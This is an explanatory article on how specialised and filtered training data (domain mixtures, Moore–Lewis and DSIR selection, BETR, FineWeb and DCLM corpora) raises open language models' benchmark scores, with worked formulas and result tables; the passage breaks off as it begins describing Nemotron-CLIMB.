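# How specialised training data lets open language models set benchmark records

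## What does it mean to win a benchmark through data?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule. A model's score depends on its network design, its size and its training text. Developers often change all three between models, so it can be hard to tell whether a new record is due to the model's design and size or to its training data.

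The answer matters most for open models, because anyone can download one and train it further. If the right training text is enough to set a record, a small team can do it without designing a network. Otherwise, records will mostly go to whoever can pay for the best general model.

### What happens to a model in training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. A small model today has a few hundred million parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions. The architecture is what training does not change, such as the number and type of layers or the way the model keeps track of word order.

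Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the text goes on with "all", the penalty is 0.82; if it goes on with "that", 2.53. The loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

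loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across a very large corpus, adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch of text to reduce the loss. To give a high probability to the right word after "The square root of 4 is" or "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", the model needs some arithmetic and literary history as well as grammar, and it can only acquire that knowledge if the corpus contains it.

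The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has published every stage of one such training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model with 7 billion parameters was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, with a heavy share of maths problems, code and question-and-answer pairs, and on another 50 billion tokens that added long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all later training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the total.

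If the developer publishes the model at this point, others can continue training it. Continued pretraining, or domain-adaptive pretraining, means running the same prediction exercise on raw text from one field. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) did this with RoBERTa, a 2019 model that predicts hidden words inside a passage instead of the next word. Training it on 7.55 billion tokens of biomedical papers reduced its loss on other biomedical papers from 1.32 to 0.99, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct hidden word rose from about 27 to about 37 per cent.

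Fine-tuning comes after pretraining. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes it as the same procedure with the same loss, on a much smaller and better dataset. The examples show the task itself, such as a question with a good answer or an instruction with a good response. Many developers add preference tuning, where each example pairs a better response with a worse one.

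Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The model writes its own answers, a checking program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) includes a very simple version, which discards every answer with a reward of 0 and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Developers still have data to choose, since they supply the problems and the checker.

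### How a score becomes a record

MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One computer-science question is which of four mathematical expressions is asymptotically largest. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so a model that guesses among four options gets about 25%. Other benchmarks run the code a model writes or check its final numerical answer.

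A leaderboard is a public ranking of such scores. GLUE, the best-known one of the late 2010s, combined nine datasets of English-language tasks. Its organisers kept the test data private, scored each submission on their own server, and ranked submissions by their average over the nine tasks. "State of the art" means the best published result to date on a given benchmark, and the lead can be very small. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) took first place on GLUE with 88.5, against 88.4 for the previous leader. It led on four of the nine tasks, and it combined the predictions of five to seven models on each task.

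Claims to a record also tend to be limited to a category. Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, as the strongest fully open model that reasons step by step before answering. Compared with Qwen 3, an open model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, it scored higher on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9), but lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (57.5 to 67.3).

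### Four things people call better data

The simplest way to win a benchmark through data is to train on more text. Google's BERT was trained on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues gathered 160 gigabytes for RoBERTa, their attempt to improve on BERT.

Data quality is a separate matter, and here it means how much useful, non-repeated content a corpus holds per token, whatever the eventual task. One part of RoBERTa's corpus, for example, consisted only of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. That filter is crude, but it uses human judgement to select pages from the open web.

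Domain fit is how closely the training text resembles the test text. Gururangan and colleagues tested RoBERTa on ChemProt, where the task is to classify relations between chemicals and proteins in scientific abstracts. The original model scored 81.9, and continued pretraining on biomedical papers raised the score to 84.2. To check whether extra training alone explained the gain, they continued pretraining another copy on Amazon reviews, and it scored 79.4. On two computer-science tasks, however, continued pretraining on news articles helped a little, though computer-science papers helped more.

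Finally, some training examples have the same form as the test task. GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems, has a training set separate from its test questions. SmolTalk2, the dataset used to train the small open model SmolLM3 after pretraining, includes synthetic questions derived from that training set. A model trained on them has practised the kind of question it will be tested on. This is legitimate as long as the training data excludes the test questions themselves. Including them is called contamination.

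In practice the four overlap. Another part of RoBERTa's corpus, Stories, held web documents filtered to resemble Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. One of the nine GLUE tasks is built from Winograd schemas. So RoBERTa's tenfold increase in text also made its training data slightly more similar to the test.

### RoBERTa against BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set records on eleven tasks and raised the best GLUE score by 7.7 points to 80.5. Newer models soon overtook it. One of them, XLNet, used a new training objective but was also trained on nearly ten times as much text, so readers could not tell from the leaderboard which of the two had raised the score.

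Liu and colleagues kept BERT's architecture, apart from a larger vocabulary that added about 20 million parameters. They dropped one of BERT's two training objectives, hid different words each time a passage was repeated, and used much larger batches. Then they added more text, and after that they trained for longer. The table shows results for two of their tests: MNLI, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD 2.0, on finding answers in a paragraph.

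| Training run | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, books and Wikipedia | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, same sources, new procedure, 100,000 steps | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB of text, 100,000 steps | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB, 300,000 steps | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB, 500,000 steps | 90.2 | 89.4 |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 3.6 points on MNLI with essentially the same network, so the gain did not need a new architecture. A new training procedure added 2.4 points and longer training added 0.9, while a tenfold increase in text added only 0.3.

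Even that split between data and procedure is rough. The first RoBERTa run processed about 800 million sequences, compared with BERT's 256 million, so "procedure" includes a lot of extra training. Liu and colleagues also reported no 500,000-step run on the small corpus, which leaves open whether the longer runs would have helped without the additional text. They acknowledged that their comparison does not separate the effect of the corpus's size from that of its diversity.

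Around 2016, Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory began arguing that training data, not new models, would drive progress. The phrase "data-centric AI" grew out of that argument, though the group recalls in *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data-Centric AI* that other people came up with the name. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, popularised the idea in 2021, observing in the newsletter The Batch that benchmark research had for decades held the data fixed while improving the code. The advantage of fixed data was that any difference in scores had to come from something else. Pretraining ended that, because each laboratory now trains on its own corpus.

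### Open weights and open data

Whether an outsider can trace a benchmark gain to its cause depends on what the developer publishes. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) separates open weights, meaning the trained parameters, from open data, meaning all or most of the text from every training stage. A fully transparent model has both, along with the code and documentation that show how the developer built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that OpenAI has described the model's training data only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

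Anyone with a model's weights can rerun a benchmark and compare the model with a rival, but the weights alone are not enough to explain the score. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that questions about the role of training data often require the data itself, or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. For example, Qwen 3 leads Olmo by ten points on GPQA. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on roughly six times as many tokens and has not published them, so nobody outside the company can check whether the lead comes from the amount of text, cleaner text, practice on science questions like GPQA's, or the model's design. Similarly, RoBERTa's weights and code are public but its original corpus is not, so Gururangan and colleagues had to approximate the corpus from similar sources before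 they could measure how much biomedical text differed from it.

Access to the training data lets researchers trace a model's behaviour to particular examples. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire worked with Olmo 3's published preference data. Preference tuning had improved the model's general abilities but had also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual examples in which the preferred response complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then altered the data and measured the effect on both the harmful compliance and the improvements in general ability.

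That was post-training, where the datasets are small. Doing the same for pretraining is expensive because the whole run has to be repeated, and the run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 graphics processors. This is one reason to publish very small models alongside their data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with the training text and 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors, so a university group can train the same architecture on two different corpora and measure how the text alone affects the score. The result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

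## Why does better-matched data raise a score?

A training run has a fixed number of tokens, and the data mixture divides them among different kinds of text. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, write a corpus with K domains as a weighted sum:

p_train = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K = Σ w_k p_k

Here p_k is the distribution of text in domain k, such as biomedical papers, and w_k is that domain's share of the tokens. Training minimises the average loss over this mixture, which likewise splits into Σ w_k L_k, where L_k is the model's loss on domain k. If biomedical papers make up 0.1% of the tokens, their loss gets 0.1% of the weight. A parameter change that helps a lot with biomedical papers but slightly harms every other domain will raise the average, so training works against it.

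If domain k makes up a fraction w_k of the training data, a run of N tokens includes w_k × N tokens from that domain. Tokens from other domains help less per token, but they still help, because web pages and novels share grammar and some facts with biomedical papers.

### A simplified model

Both contributions fit into one formula. Let w be the domain's share, and let n be the number of relevant tokens plus a fraction t of all the others:

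n = w × N + t × (1 − w) × N

L(n) = L_min + a × n^(−b)

L_min is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, since no model can predict every next word. The rest, a × n^(−b), is the reducible loss. The constant a sets its size, and b sets how fast it falls as n grows. Researchers use such curves, called scaling laws, to predict the loss of real models. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives about 0.20 as a typical value of b. The model and numbers below are illustrative.

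If N = 100 billion, t = 0.01 and b = 0.25, a domain with a 0.1% share supplies 0.1 billion tokens and the other 99.9 billion count as about 1 billion, so n is about 1.1 billion. At a 5% share, the domain supplies 5 billion tokens and the rest count as 0.95 billion, so n is 5.95 billion. This makes n about 5.4 times as large, and 5.4^(−0.25) is about 0.66, so the reducible loss falls by about 34%.

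| Domain | Share of corpus | n (billions) | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly covered | 0.1% → 5% | 1.1 → 5.95 | 34% |
| Well covered | 20% → 24% | 20.8 → 24.8 | 4% |

The two changes add similar amounts of relevant text, 4.9 billion tokens and 4 billion. The gain is about eight times larger where the general corpus has little relevant text, because the curve is steepest there. To get the same 34% without changing the mixture, a developer would need about 541 billion tokens. In this example the better mixture has a compute multiplier of 5.4 for that domain, meaning that the same result would take 5.4 times as much training computation without it. If all the other text were a single domain, the better mixture would raise its reducible loss by just over 1%.

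The gain also depends on t, the usefulness of general text relative to domain text. If general text were half as useful (t = 0.5), raising the share of domain text from 0.1% to 5% would cut the reducible loss by only about 1%. A domain that is rare in the corpus can therefore gain little from extra domain text if general text already covers most of what it requires.

### How the formula compares with real training runs

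Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, fitted a similar formula to more than 2,000 training runs at Apple. Their models had 101 to 805 million parameters and trained on plentiful general text mixed with limited target text, such as German or mathematical web pages. The formula counts general tokens at full value and multiplies target tokens by a fitted factor, which serves the same purpose as t. They fitted it to the first half of each run and used it to predict the loss in the second half. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the formula scored 0.95 for German and 0.88 for maths. A formula that treated all tokens alike scored −40.7 and −0.49.

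The worked example assumes that 5 billion tokens of domain text exist. Often there are fewer, so the developer has to repeat the text, and each repetition adds less than the one before. A common rule of thumb allows about four passes, but it comes from training runs that repeated the whole corpus. When Sedova and colleagues repeated only the target text and kept supplying fresh general text, the best number of passes rose to as many as 15 to 20. With too many passes, the loss on new target text rose again.

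They also found that a looser match can work better if it brings in more text. In one set of experiments, they ranked web documents by quality and used the best ones as the target text. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens and gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens of training. Documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles gave a lower loss of 2.33.

The simplified model is crudest in using a single value of t, because some kinds of text help a domain far more than others. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated these effects from 52 open models whose pretraining mixtures are public. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the exponent b was 0.45 for a full mixture and 0.18 for the same mixture without its code. Doubling the tokens cuts the reducible loss by 27% at 0.45, but by only 12% at 0.18. Maths text was also associated with faster improvement on programming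 benchmarks, while books and encyclopedia articles were associated with slower improvement. Other differences between the models could explain some of these associations. To test their formula, Hamidieh and colleagues trained new models on the mixtures it rated best and worst, and the results matched the predicted order.

### Measuring fit by vocabulary and by loss

To use any of this, a developer needs a way to tell which text is relevant. One way is to compare vocabulary. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, count how often each word w occurs in a benchmark, Q(w), and in a training corpus, P(w), and then compute:

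cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Cross-entropy, measured in bits per word, is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes, up to 3.4 billion parameters, on samples of web corpora, using the same recipe each time. On all ten benchmarks they tested, corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy. Almost every benchmark word appeared in every corpus, so the difference came from how often the words appeared.

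Their results also separate domain fit from data quality. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, has a better reputation than the older C4, and training on it gave better scores on science questions. But training on C4 gave better scores on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and C4's vocabulary also matched HellaSwag's more closely.

The measure based on word counts ignores word order, and it did not rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar or arithmetic. A model's loss on held-out domain text, meaning text from the domain that the model was not trained on, does reflect word order. Gururangan and colleagues used this loss to track RoBERTa's biomedical training. But a low loss can mean either that the text resembles what the model has already seen or that the text is easy to predict.

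### The Moore–Lewis score

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, dealt with this ambiguity by subtracting one loss from another. Their method trains one model on domain text and another on a random sample of the general corpus, and then computes the average loss per word of each candidate sentence s under both:

score(s) = loss under the domain model − loss under the general model

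The developer keeps the sentences with the lowest scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the domain is biomedicine and each model gives every word a fixed probability, whatever comes before it. The biomedical model gives "enzymes" a probability of 1 in 2,000, "bind" 1 in 2,000 and "calcium" 1 in 4,000. The general model gives each of these words a probability 50 times lower. The biomedical model gives "we", "went" and "home" probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 4,000, and the general model gives them 1 in 200, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. The table averages the penalties for the three words in each sentence.

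| Sentence | Loss, biomedical model | Loss, general model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| enzymes bind calcium | (7.60 + 7.60 + 8.29) / 3 = 7.83 | (11.51 + 11.51 + 12.21) / 3 = 11.74 | −3.91 |
| we went home | (4.61 + 9.21 + 8.29) / 3 = 7.37 | (5.30 + 7.60 + 6.91) / 3 = 6.60 | +0.77 |

"We went home" has the lower loss under the biomedical model because "we" is a very common word. Selecting by domain loss alone would therefore put it first, but the subtraction reverses the order.

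Moore and Lewis wanted text that resembled the debates of the European Parliament, and they had 3.4 billion tokens of general text to choose from. They trained simple models that predict each word from the three before it, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on held-out debates. Training on the whole corpus gave a perplexity of 135. Selecting text by domain loss alone gave 124 with 36% of the corpus. Selecting by the difference score gave 101 with less than 7%, so the model did better at this task when more than nine-tenths of the text was left out.

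Without the division by sentence length, the score mostly tracked length and favoured very short sentences, and the selection was not significantly better than a random one.

Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, praised the method but pointed out some structural problems. If the domain text and the general corpus come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so the method can't rank them. The chosen sentences may also fail to cover the domain, because each one only has to suit the domain model individually. The score also doesn't indicate how many sentences to keep, so a developer has to try several cut-offs.

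### Importance resampling and matching to a benchmark

Importance resampling selects text at random with unequal chances, whereas the Moore–Lewis method applies a cut-off. The best-known version is DSIR, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023. It assigns every short sequence of words to a numbered bucket and measures how often each bucket occurs in the target text and in the general corpus. A document's weight is its probability under the target frequencies divided by its probability under the general ones. DSIR then draws documents with chances proportional to their weights, so that the selection resembles the target. The logarithm of the weight is essentially a Moore–Lewis score with the sign reversed and without the division by length.

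Kim and colleagues compared DSIR with random selection and with their own filter, which removes the documents that most worsen the vocabulary match. The target was the combined vocabulary of seven benchmarks, mostly on science and common sense. They trained models with 3.3 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens from each selection. These are the results for FineWeb-Edu:

| Selection method | Cross-entropy with target (bits) | Accuracy, 7 target benchmarks | Accuracy, 4 other benchmarks |
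|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.32 | 62.8% | 44.9% |
| DSIR | 11.20 | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Vocabulary filter | 10.93 | 64.6% | 45.6% |

DSIR did raise target accuracy by one point in a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues attribute much of DSIR's shortfall to a length bias in its document scores, similar to the one Moore and Lewis corrected by dividing by length. Kim and colleagues also describe their gains as an upper bound, because the filter used the benchmarks' vocabulary. Contamination explains only a small part of the gain. In one test, they removed documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark, and 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained.

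Kim and colleagues' largest test used an in-house model with 30 billion parameters. A second stage of pretraining on 2 trillion tokens had raised its MMLU score from 71.2 to 75.6. A stage one-tenth as long, using filtered web text, raised it to 74.3. They compared this with the longer stage rather than with an equally short stage on unfiltered text, so some of the saving may reflect diminishing returns from longer training.

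Newer methods compare texts by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) uses Wikipedia passages as the target. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the training examples of ten benchmarks. Its method, BETR, ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to each benchmark example and scores each document by its best rank. A fast classifier trained on these scores then predicts scores for trillions of tokens of web text, and the developer keeps the top 10%.

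Across more than 500 training runs, BETR had an average compute multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text and 2.1 over an existing filter for general quality. The multiplier over unfiltered text varied widely by benchmark. It was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun or blank refers to. The proposed explanation is that the knowledge for science questions sits in particular documents, while the skill for WinoGrande can come from almost any text. In the simplified model, WinoGrande would have a high t.

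BETR can also select data for a single benchmark, but this can greatly lower scores on others. A model trained on data selected for HellaSwag scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, which is barely above guessing. With data selected for MMLU, the same architecture scored 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU. Selecting for all ten benchmarks together gave 59.9 on HellaSwag and 48.9 on MMLU, close to the best on both. But on 39 other benchmarks, a model trained on the ten-benchmark selection averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for a model trained on data from the general quality filter.

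### Selection by influence on a target task

Vocabulary and embeddings compare one text with another. Influence-based selection estimates how training on a given example would change the model's loss on the target task. The gradient of an example z, written g(z), is a list of numbers that shows how the loss on z changes as each parameter increases. One training step on z moves the parameters by −η × g(z), where η is a small step size. The loss on the target then changes by approximately:

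−η × g(target) · g(z)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For instance, a model with only two parameters might have a target gradient of (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) then scores 2 + 1 = 3, so training on it lowers the target loss. An example with gradient (1, −2) scores 0 and makes almost no difference, while one with gradient (−1, 0) scores −2 and raises the target loss.

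The method LESS brought this approach to fine-tuning in 2024. *PRISM* (2026) refines the target gradient by weighting target examples according to how far the model already prefers the desired response, whereas earlier methods often weighted them equally. The approach is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, as *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains, because the gradients usually depend on answers the model has not yet written, and generating them takes a lot of computation.

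The estimate holds for one step from the model's current parameters, but pretraining takes many thousands of steps. *BLISS* (2025) criticises single-step scores for missing the cumulative effect of a selection. It instead trains a scoring model alongside a small language model and keeps the top 20% of the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the examples that move a model most strongly towards its final parameters change during training, so a selection made early in a run may become out of date. Axelrod's point about coverage applies here too. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) notes that methods such as LESS can find valuable individual examples while overlooking the overall distribution of the selection.

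*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects data without using gradients. It runs target examples through an existing language model, identifies the small set of internal units that matter most for processing them, and ranks candidate documents by how similar their sets are to those of the examples. Across six benchmarks, this improved results by 4.9% on average over random selection.

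### Why a lower loss need not raise a score

All these methods aim, directly or indirectly, at a lower loss on some target text, but a benchmark counts correct answers. On a multiple-choice question, a model typically gets the point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. Suppose further training raises the probability of the correct option from 0.20 to 0.28 and lowers that of a wrong one from 0.30 to 0.29. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.61 to 1.27, but the model still gets the question wrong. Moving one more percentage point from the wrong option to the correct one would make the model's answer correct, with almost no change in loss.

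Loss also averages over every token in a text, including many that no benchmark tests. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) continued the pretraining of two small Llama models on 400 million tokens of company reports to the US securities regulator. The loss on other reports fell, mostly within the first 200 million tokens, while the loss on Wikipedia stayed flat. Ponnock suggests that the extra text mainly refined the models' grasp of terminology and phrasing, since these reports follow regular conventions. A model can improve at that without getting better at tasks such as judging a company's risks. The study didn't test the models on any financial task, so it doesn't show whether they became more useful.

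Better-matched data has tended to improve accuracy less than loss where researchers have measured both. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on general web text, then continued training 16 copies, each on one cluster of similar documents. Compared with a single model of the same size and total training budget, the specialised models had 9.33% lower perplexity on average across five kinds of specialised text, such as legal documents and scientific papers. On eight question-answering benchmarks, the gain in accuracy was only 1.5 to 2%.

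The choice of target text can matter more than how low the loss gets. Shukor and colleagues trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. The models differed only in the share of their data that came from each of seven sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. For one model, they chose the shares that their scaling law predicted would minimise the average loss over the seven sources. For another, they chose the shares predicted to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use in post-training. BoolQ, in the last column, is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

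| Mixture | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares of the corpus | 25 | 71 | 51 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 70 | 46 |
| Lowest predicted average loss | 32 | 72 | 60 |
| Lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes | 37 | 72 | 67 |

The model with the lowest average loss on its own training sources was five points behind on MMLU and seven behind on BoolQ. The four models scored within two points of one another on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language, so the change of mixture that raised the MMLU score from guessing level to 37 hardly affected HellaSwag.

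## How is web text filtered and mixed, and what does it gain?

Selection methods such as Moore–Lewis and BETR choose among documents that developers have already extracted and cleaned. Most of those documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. To turn it into a training corpus, developers extract the text, remove duplicates, filter pages with simple rules, score the remaining pages with a trained classifier, and often mix in other sources.

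Two projects from 2024 measured how much these steps improve models. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots. To test a step, the researchers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. They trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 processor-hours. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned the same idea into a contest. It supplies 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and a fixed training recipe, so entrants can compete only on data. Its main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means all answers are right.

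### Extraction and duplicates

A web page's HTML contains menus, notices and advertisements around the main text. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much of this clutter, and they got better models by extracting the text from the HTML themselves. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.7 on CORE when trained on Common Crawl's text and 24.5 when trained on text from the extractor that Hugging Face used. This 3.8-point gain is larger than the one from their best classifier at the same model size.

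The web also repeats itself, through mirror sites and templates. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash. It treats a document as the set of its five-word sequences, and the similarity s of two documents is the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. A hash function gives each sequence a random-looking number, and the document's MinHash is the smallest of these. Two documents have the same MinHash with probability s, because any of the combined sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. Penedo and colleagues computed 112 MinHashes per document, in 14 groups of 8, and counted two documents as duplicates if all 8 values in any group matched:

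P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75, and above 99.9% at 0.9, so the method acts as a fairly sharp cut-off near 0.75.

Removing duplicates within each web snapshot separately gave much better scores than removing them across all 96 snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first tried the latter, starting with the newest snapshot. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them did little better than one trained on text with all its duplicates. In one snapshot from 2013, the 31 billion tokens that were kept gave a worse model than the text that was removed, and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online and recur in later snapshots, so removing every recurrence from the old snapshots leaves the junk. Removing duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens.

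### Rules

Before removing duplicates, Penedo and colleagues blocked adult sites, kept only English pages and applied some basic rules against repetition. They added more rules because models trained on C4, an older and smaller corpus, still scored higher on HellaSwag. C4's strongest rule drops every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, but it removes about 30% of all tokens.

They looked for gentler rules by computing more than 50 statistics on two versions of the 2013 snapshot, one good and one bad, and noting where the two differed. This gave 16 candidate rules. They trained a model on the output of each and kept the three that raised the average benchmark score most. These drop a page if:

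- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

| Step | Tokens left | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| English only, blocklist, basic rules | 36 trillion | Better than unfiltered text |
| Duplicates removed within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Level with RefinedWeb, a strong earlier corpus |
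| C4's lighter rules and the three new ones | 15 trillion | About 1% higher average from the new rules |
| Classifier for educational value | 1.3 trillion | MMLU 33 → 37, ARC 46 → 57 |

### Two classifiers and what they treat as good text

Rules based on features such as punctuation counts can't separate clear explanations from tidy press releases. For FineWeb-Edu, the last row of the table, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep it from favouring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

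Scoring 15 trillion tokens with such a large model would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it. The classifier grades each page by applying a linear formula, fitted to 410,000 of the large model's scores, to the page's embedding. They tried several cut-offs and kept pages graded 3 or higher, because this gave the best balance between results on knowledge benchmarks and on others such as HellaSwag. About 9% of FineWeb passed.

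The DCLM classifier is simpler. It uses fastText, a fast program that scores text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, used as bad examples. The good examples were OpenHermes 2.5, the dataset of instructions and answers that Shukor and colleagues used as a target, and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations of difficult subjects. The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, contains the top-scoring 10% of documents.

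Using Wikipedia as the good examples, in place of the instructions and Reddit posts, lowered the CORE score of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 41.0 to 35.7. Li and colleagues compared filters on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which scored 30.2 with fastText, 28.6 with a filter that asked a language model whether each page was helpful, and 27.5 with no classifier. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training data.

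FineWeb-Edu selects text that a chat model would rate as suitable for a school lesson, and DCLM selects text that reads like an answer to a question. Benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC consist of school and university questions. Both classifiers are described as measures of quality, but they probably also partly measure how well the text fits the benchmarks' domain.

Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter architecture on about 280 billion tokens from each corpus:

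| Corpus | CORE | MMLU | Average of all 53 DCLM tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

A longer run, on 2.6 trillion tokens that also included code and maths, reached 63.7 on MMLU. The previous best model with public training data scored 57.1 after 4.5 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 66.2 after 15 trillion. The new model used an ordinary network, so its record among models with public training data came mainly from the training text.

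### Mixing in other sources

Developers have traditionally added Wikipedia, books, research papers and code to their web text. Li and colleagues tested whether this helps by replacing a third of the web text in several corpora with such sources.

| Web corpus | CORE, web text only | CORE, one-third other sources |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama (web part) | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
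| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The extra sources helped less as the web text improved, and they made results worse with the best corpus. This finding is limited to this particular recipe and to CORE, which mostly tests language understanding. Li and colleagues say their models were weaker on code and maths, and they added text in those subjects for the long training run.

Newer corpora are built from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline or compared against them. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) filters FineWeb down to about 1 trillion English tokens and adds another 120 billion tokens from a Chinese counterpart. Its main change is a way to check how candidate data affects a model using less compute. FineWeb had to train a new model on 28 billion tokens to test each candidate rule. The lighter check lets developers test and revise the classifier itself. Small models trained from scratch on Ultra-FineWeb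 did better than models trained on FineWeb-Edu.

### How Nemotron-CLIMB searches for a mixture

Topic is another way to divide a corpus, and the web does not come with topic labels. NVIDIA, the chip company, published a method in 2025 that finds topics and then searches for the best share of each. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIMB*, describe four stages. (The method is now called Nemotron-CLIMB.)

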